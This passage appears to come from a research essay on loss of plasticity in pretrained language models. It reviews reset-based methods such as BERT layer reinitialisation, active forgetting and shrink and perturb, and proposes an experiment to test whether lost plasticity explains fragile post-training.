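Resets treat damage after it has occurred, so they could provide more direct evidence of it. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave BERT's top layers new random weights before fine-tuning it on small datasets. This often sped up learning and improved the results, so pretrained weights can be a worse starting point than random ones in some layers. But the top layers are the most specialized for BERT's pretraining task of filling in missing words, so they may have been a poor match for the new tasks without being any harder to train.

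Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, repeatedly reset the token embeddings while pretraining RoBERTa, so the rest of the network had to adapt to fresh embeddings each time. When they later taught the model new languages by training new embeddings, it learned faster than an ordinary model and did better when data were scarce, especially in languages distant from English. The method prepares a model for one kind of change, but its success doesn't show that ordinary pretraining had damaged the model.

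Resetting individual units would more closely match the remedies that work in small networks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list several candidates for their models, including continual backpropagation for dormant units and shrink and perturb for attention heads that have become too diffuse or too concentrated, but they did not try any. They also mention a 2026 algorithm by Cho and colleagues for preserving plasticity and old knowledge in models with over a billion parameters. Its evaluation covered only eight tasks, which may be too few for a loss of plasticity to appear.

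Kim and colleagues strengthened OLMo's least active memory vectors, which is similar to resetting units but milder. This helped only the final checkpoint, as we would expect from a repair. If it had helped every checkpoint equally, it would more likely be a general improvement to fine-tuning.

Shrink and perturb is a particular problem for language models because it adds noise to every weight. Springer and colleagues found that noise of a given size does more harm after longer pretraining, so the treatment may erase the most knowledge from the models that supposedly need it most. Resetting only inactive units is safer, since they contribute little to the output. But the reset units start with no useful function, and a few thousand fine-tuning examples may be too few for them to learn one.

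A failed reset would not by itself rule out loss of plasticity, because the reset might have left the inactive units inactive, erased enough knowledge to cancel out any improvement in learning, or needed longer training to show a benefit. A more informative experiment would first apply the reset to a model with a measured decline in learning, such as one of the Zyphra models, and check that it learns Vietnamese faster again. It would then apply the same reset to an early and a late checkpoint before instruction tuning. If the reset restored the learning of Vietnamese but did not help instruction tuning, the model would have lost plasticity, but that loss would not be what made its post-training fragile.
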